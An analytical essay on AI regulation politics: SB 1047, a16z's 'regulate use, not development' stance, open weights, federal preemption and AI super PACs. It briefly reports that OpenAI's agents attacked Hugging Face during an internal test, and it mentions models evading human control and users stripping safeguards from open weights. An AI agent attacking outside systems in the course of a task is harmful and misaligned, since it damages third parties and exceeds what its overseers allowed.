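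Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

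Only the attorney general could sue for breaches of these duties. If a breach caused injury or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later breaches. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages and order a developer to stop.

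### Whose description was right

a16z set out its case in an interview with one of its partners. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" and "a regressive tax on AI innovation". In a letter of 1 July, Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator of misleading founders. a16z (2024) replied on 2 August through its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The bill kept changing throughout. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, so a claim that fails against the final text may have been true when somebody made it.

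**Startups.** Midha argued that as algorithms improved and computing got cheaper, the threshold would soon cover many more models. Those trends would instead tend to exempt models. A model that needed fewer than 10^26 operations was outside the bill however capable it was, and once that much computing cost less than $100 million, a model trained with exactly that much would be outside it too. Ramaswamy wrote that even early-stage startups routinely spend over $100 million on training, but his evidence was that several had raised that much from investors, not that they had spent it on computing for one model. He also counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, but their makers had trained them from scratch, and that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. According to Wiener, nobody had yet publicly released a covered model.

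Ramaswamy was right, however, that the fine-tuning clause had a gap. In early August it had no minimum cost, so it could have covered smaller companies as prices fell. The legislature added the $10 million minimum later that month.

The July version of the bill made developers certify their safety assessments under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, which was false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Midha made a similar mistake when he spoke of criminal liability for what "downstream users" do. Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but objected that officers would be swearing to guesses about how likely disasters were. That complaint was reasonable, and the final bill dropped the perjury clause.

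**Proof of safety.** Midha said developers would have to prove their models could not possibly do harm. The July text required "reasonable assurance", which it expressly distinguished from certainty. The final text required "reasonable care", a standard courts routinely apply.

Wiener said that the "kill switch" requirement covered only models in the developer's control. Ramaswamy replied that the definition applied the word "controlled" to modified copies of a model but not to the model itself. He had read it correctly, and a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory gives the same definition. A June amendment was meant to exempt openly licensed models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The final text resolved this by limiting the shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer".

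Wiener told founders that leaving California would not help, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Even the final text contains no such clause. Ramaswamy noticed this and argued that the bill unlawfully burdened commerce between states, and also that developers could escape it by moving. Both men sounded more confident than they could be, because courts would have had to decide how far the bill reached.

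Even after the legislature narrowed the bill, its final version allowed penalties for an imminent threat and court orders before any harm occurred. Wiener was wrong to write that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs".

Overall, a16z exaggerated more than Wiener did, and it did so on the points that mattered most to founders. But its lawyer read the bill carefully, and several of the August amendments fixed problems he had identified.

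### The problem with open weights

Midha's best objection was that a developer would be responsible for models that other people had modified. He compared this to blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car the driver had altered. The clause defining modified copies was clumsily drafted, but it was evidently meant to keep the original developer responsible unless someone else spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. That responsibility was to take reasonable care that the copies did not cause critical harm.

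A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do that by watching how customers use it. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer watch, and users can strip out safeguards for far less than $10 million. A court might still have found publishing reasonable, but a cautious lawyer would have worried. The bill therefore favoured closed models to some extent, though it never mentioned them, and this is the strongest part of a16z's complaint.

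Organizations with much less money at stake shared the concern. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI sent Wiener joint criticisms of the bill in August 2024. Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, but EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains them, had no model near the bill's threshold. Midha was less detached, since he was a director of Mistral and Andreessen was a director of Facebook, the two companies Midha praised for releasing weights.

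### Who supported the bill

If Andreessen's theory applied to California's SB 1047, the biggest AI companies should have supported the bill, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI's opposition is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because Altman had proposed licences, which the bill didn't require. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government.

Anthropic asked for changes in July. Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that the legislature adopted several of them. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose xAI was building models on that scale, also supported the bill, though he said it was a tough call. a16z had invested in xAI that spring.

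Anthropic and Musk's company would have had to bear the bill's costs, while startups below the threshold would have borne none. This weakens the argument, which a defender of the theory could make, that Anthropic and Musk were the bootleggers. Most of Yandle's clues also count against it, because the bill burdened the largest developers and exempted new entrants. Anthropic's amendments removed a planned regulatory division and limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred, which relaxed the bill for its competitors as well.

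A defender might also say that the big companies were waiting for a federal law they could control, which may be true of OpenAI. But if support for regulation proves capture, and opposition proves that a company is waiting for a better chance at capture, then no evidence could count against the theory. Andreessen makes the same complaint about people who fear that AI will cause human extinction.

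The closest thing to a bootlegger was Dan Hendrycks, on the safety side. He ran the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. A law that required testing could have brought Gray Swan customers. After critics pointed this out in July 2024, Hendrycks gave up his stake. He had a real conflict of interest, but that is little evidence of whether the tests were a good idea.

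### The veto and the alliance with Microsoft

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was to which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He wrote in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

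The first point is nearly the opposite of a16z's complaint about startups, because it suggests that the bill should have covered more developers. The second resembles a16z's rule that the law should regulate use and not development. a16z got the result it wanted, but Newsom did not cite its argument about cartels or accuse the bill's supporters of capture. He also said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

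Five weeks after the veto, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint policy statement with Microsoft's two most senior executives, Satya Nadella and Brad Smith. They wanted rules to target the misuse of AI and to apply only where the benefits exceeded the costs. They also argued that copyright law should not stop machines from learning from published work, a rule that would save both large and small developers money.

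Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, so it was the kind of company the essay had warned about. Working with it did not contradict the essay, because the statement asked for lighter rules and no barrier against newcomers. But it does weaken the picture of startups on one side and giants seeking regulation on the other, since a16z and one of the world's biggest companies had the same interests on this question.

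### The charge against Amodei

The argument came up again in November 2026, when Amodei proposed a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

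The charge is more plausible here than it was against SB 1047. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, so this time the leading companies want government to act. A power to block training is also much closer to Altman's licences than anything in Wiener's bill was. If the officials using it are cautious, a newcomer with little influence in Washington could find it very hard to catch up. On the other hand, a compulsory wait would delay the companies at the frontier without holding back those well behind it.

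Amodei would run an AI company whether or not he was sincere, so that fact cannot settle the question. The details of a bill could be better evidence. Exemptions for existing models, or a requirement to use methods that only the leading companies have developed, would be signs of capture. So would private lobbying to weaken Anthropic's duties while keeping those of its competitors. It would count in Amodei's favour if Anthropic accepted the waiting period before any law required it, or supported a rule that made it lose customers and let a rival gain ground. Similarly, a16z says it wants strict laws against harmful uses of AI, and its support for such a law would be most convincing if the law imposed real costs on companies it owns.

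## How did a16z carry the essay's programme into open weights and federal preemption?

Over the three years after the essay, a16z turned Andreessen's advice into a rule that legislators should regulate how people use AI but not its development. The firm relies on that rule when it defends open weights and when it asks Congress to override state AI laws. It has dropped Andreessen's 2023 position that startups should get no help from government, and now asks for public computing power and research money.

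### From manifesto to lobbying

Four months after the essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended its argument from AI to all technology. Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that to let people die for want of it "is a form of murder". He counted the deaths that delay would cause but not those that haste might cause, though a drug regulator has to weigh both. His list of enemies, which he said were ideas and not people, included existential risk, regulatory capture and the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should be held back until its makers can show it is safe. He also argued that comparative advantage guarantees high employment, an argument missing from the essay's pages on jobs.

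Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, treated the manifesto as a sequel to the June "screed". But the manifesto was of little use to lobbyists because it proposes no AI law and never mentions open source.

Two weeks later President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and a16z sent him a letter of concern. The Press Herald named the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral among the signatories. Both the letter and *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, which a16z submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, stated that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its answers. The firm offered this as a reason to trust open models. The problem was still unsolved, and Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had spoken for the letter in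 the press, later admitted that the claim was false.

Horowitz told Axios (2024) that parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". But the order had only warned of risks from open weights and asked for a study.

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for startups. They promised to support politicians who helped startups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of their party or their positions on other issues. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) pointed out that a16z had already given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to one that campaigns for the cryptocurrency industry.

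Two complaints in the agenda support Karpf's charge of self-interest. a16z's founders objected to a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and to regulators who stop big companies from buying startups. When a startup sells to Google, its investors make money and Google has one fewer competitor. A sale that benefits a startup's owners can therefore reduce the competition that the essay said startups were meant to provide.

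### "Regulate use, not development"

The essay's position was that existing law covers nearly all misuse of AI, and that legislators can ban any harmful use that is still legal. This became a general rule about where new law belongs. The clearest link between the two is an article by Collin McCune, who runs a16z's government affairs. McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*, credited Andreessen's essay with highlighting the "baptists and bootleggers" problem and repeated its example of the Dodd-Frank Act. He wrote that AI already falls under many laws, that new rules should close "real gaps", and that they should focus "on use – not development". (He also wrote that SB 1047 would have banned open source, which it would not have done.)

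McCune's article shows that the firm's lobbyists use the essay, but he credits it only with the point about bootleggers, so the article doesn't show that the rule came from the essay. In a16z's podcast *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, called the rule "the cornerstone of our approach" and said that McCune, Andreessen, Horowitz and the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, had settled it before he arrived.

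The new rule is easier to defend than the claim that existing law is enough, because a16z can now support a new statute whenever somebody finds a gap. Perault defends the rule on practical grounds. He doubts that requiring companies to write impact assessments would prevent much fraud, but thinks the threat of prosecution might, and victims would have some recourse. Assessments and audits also cost a startup proportionally more than a large company.

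This is persuasive about fraud or discrimination, where a person does the harm and a court can remedy some of it. It works less well for harm that occurs before customers use a model. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, there was no customer to punish, and only a rule about how developers run their tests would have applied.

The firm has made exceptions of its own. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z published in December 2025, makes nine proposals to Congress. One is that a federal office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological or nuclear attacks and for "the ability to evade human control". This is a considerable change, because Andreessen had called the idea of AI escaping human control a category error. Another proposal is a national disclosure standard for the more powerful models. Developers would publish a model's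 maker, release date, intended uses, languages, terms of service and the period its training data covers, none of which would show whether the model was dangerous.

### The case for open weights

a16z's fullest defence of open models is by Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They argue that free models let small companies compete without the expense of training their own, and cite research estimating that a switch from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent. Academics benefit too, because they can repeat and check one another's work.

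They also argue that outsiders can inspect open systems for flaws. This is truer of code than of weights, which nobody can read line by line. Open models still have an advantage, because outsiders can run tests on them that the maker of a closed model would never permit.

In July 2026 a16z joined Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that when attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They openly acknowledged the main objection, that after release "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace.

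A developer cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it. It also cannot stop users from removing the model's safeguards, as critics of SB 1047 knew. When the NTIA, the federal agency that conducted the study Biden had ordered, asked for public comment in 2024, it listed the falling cost of removing safeguards and the lack of monitoring among the concerns.

Scholars at Stanford HAI (2024), a university AI institute, urged NTIA to judge open models by their "marginal risk", the danger they add to what closed models and search engines already make possible. NTIA adopted this test in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. Ramaswamy and Perault treat the report as a vindication.

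That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2024, but the test has to be repeated as models improve, because its result depends on what they can do. A model that can break into a well-defended network adds much more to an attacker's abilities than a search engine does. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall the weights. Ramaswamy and Perault warn against "bans in disguise", such as a duty to revoke a licence that is by definition irrevocable. A test before release is not a ban of that kind, since the developer still has sole control of the weights at that point.

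### China's lead

The 2023 plan called for both open source without barriers and American dominance. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. Ramaswamy and Perault admit that China leads. They write that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source AI use Chinese tools, and that in January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen became the world's most widely adopted open model family.

They put part of the blame on American policymakers, whose talk of licences and restrictions after ChatGPT "likely cast a shadow" over open development. This may be partly right, since investors dislike legal uncertainty. But by their own account the proposals failed, and Meta went on releasing open models while legislators debated them. A commercial explanation seems at least as likely. The leading American companies could charge for access to their best models, so publishing the weights would have cost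 them a lot of revenue. Chinese companies had fewer foreign customers to lose and could win users quickly by giving their models away.

Their remedy is for government to promote American open models. They want agencies to consider open tools when buying software, and public money to fund open research and shared computing facilities for startups. They argue that whoever supplies the models others build on will shape the "incentives and norms" of the world's AI. This makes the two halves of the 2023 plan compatible, because dominance now means having the most users and no longer requires keeping the technology from China.

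The argument about norms has a weakness, though. If users can remove an open model's safeguards, they can also remove its American or Chinese values. Most users probably keep the defaults, so the developer would still have some influence, but less than a company has over a closed model on its own servers.

### Fifty states or one Congress

Preemption does not appear in the essay but is now one of a16z's main causes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz wrote a version for the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, cautioned that the vote had more to do with how the measure was drafted to fit the rules for budget bills than with opposition to the idea. An attempt to add preemption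 to that year's defence bill also failed.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every preemption move since the order, arguing that no president or agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

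The order also told officials to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, they cover seven areas, from child protection to preemption. Perault was pleased that they included measures against fraud and few rules on development. McCune said that one of the White House officials who deserved credit for the administration's AI policy was a former a16z colleague. This is evidence that a16z had access to the White House, but not that it wrote the policy.

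The most serious attempt at a bargain came in June, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill in the House. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the bill would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

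The draft divided federal and state power much as a16z does, but it also would have required the kind of audit that Perault dismisses as paperwork. Only four very large companies would have had to undergo one, so his point about the cost to startups would not apply.

Congress still has not passed a general AI law, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to remain but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

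The best argument for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state. If California regulates how companies train models, its rule effectively applies to the whole country, although nobody in other states voted for it. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that someone who publishes a model cannot control whether New Yorkers run it. McCune counted more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, but most bills never become law.

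The states reply that Congress has offered nothing in exchange. Sanders and Schneier (2025) made this case in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, when Congress seemed unable to pass rules of its own. Opposition is bipartisan. The Daily Upside reported that a Republican legislator from South Carolina wrote a protest letter that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his own AI bill, "We have a right to do this." A weak federal law would not satisfy opponents either. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* warns that such a law could work as a moratorium under another name. For example, California already requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports, and a16z's proposed list of model facts could replace that law with a much less demanding one.

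a16z's plan would also do less for startups than its rhetoric suggests. It leaves the states free to regulate harmful uses in consumer protection, mental health, insurance and education. Most startups build products on somebody else's model, so they would still face fifty sets of rules. The companies that train models would get the single national standard, and the largest of those are not Little Tech.

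### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z's founders and their allies took the dispute into elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These committees may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. The network wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to filings reviewed by Fortune (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Andreessen is now allied with a leader of one of the big AI companies he once warned against, as he was with Microsoft in 2024.

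Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Its biggest fight with Leading the Future came in June 2026 over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. Stan put Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the a16z side did not get a friendlier candidate.

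After that the networks became cautious. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. It also reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

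Committees linked to Leading the Future made the largest bet on a competitive general-election race, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost in November to a Democrat who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost, but it was a bad year for Republicans generally, so their defeats are weak evidence that voters turn against candidates backed by AI money. Voters' rejection of data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day is much more direct evidence of their mood. Leading the Future has a little over $20 million left.

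### 2023 and 2026 compared

| Subject | The essay in 2023 | a16z by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | No regulatory barriers | No bans, open or disguised, and no liability for other people's misuse |
| China | The West must win | The same aim, with an admission that China leads in open models |
| Capture | Big companies want a protected cartel | The same warning, now also about licences and benchmarks |
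| New law | Ban harmful uses that are still legal | Also federal rules on children, disclosure and security testing |
| Help for startups | None | Public computing, data and research funding |
| State law | No mention | Congress governs development and states police harmful use |
| Elections | No mention | $50 million from the two founders |

a16z's clearest reversal is its request for public support. In its submission *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm told the government that federal policy "must prioritize tech startups". It has also proposed a National AI Competitiveness Institute, which would give startups and researchers affordable computing, data and testing tools. A facility open to every newcomer is less objectionable than a subsidy for chosen firms, and universities would also benefit. But a16z's funds own stakes in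 numerous AI developers, as the submission notes, so taxpayers would cover some of the costs of companies it partly owns.

On child safety, a16z has accepted rules that could hurt its own financial interests. Its roadmap would require parental consent for children under 13, parental controls for teenagers, and a plan for responding to users who talk about suicide. Character.AI, a chatbot company popular with teenagers in which a16z was an early investor, would have to comply. But a16z gives up little, because Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats the month before the roadmap came out.

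McCune remains suspicious of safety testing. In the 2026 podcast he imagined the ten biggest laboratories writing benchmarks for a regulator to approve, which would let them shape the rules until "no one else is going to be able to compete". The same objection would apply to the federal vetting of new models that began that year, if the big laboratories wrote the tests. It is much weaker if a government office designs them, as a16z itself suggested. The firm has conceded less to those who want to slow development. Its roadmap would have the government measure whether a model can evade human control, but would give it no power to delay one that can.
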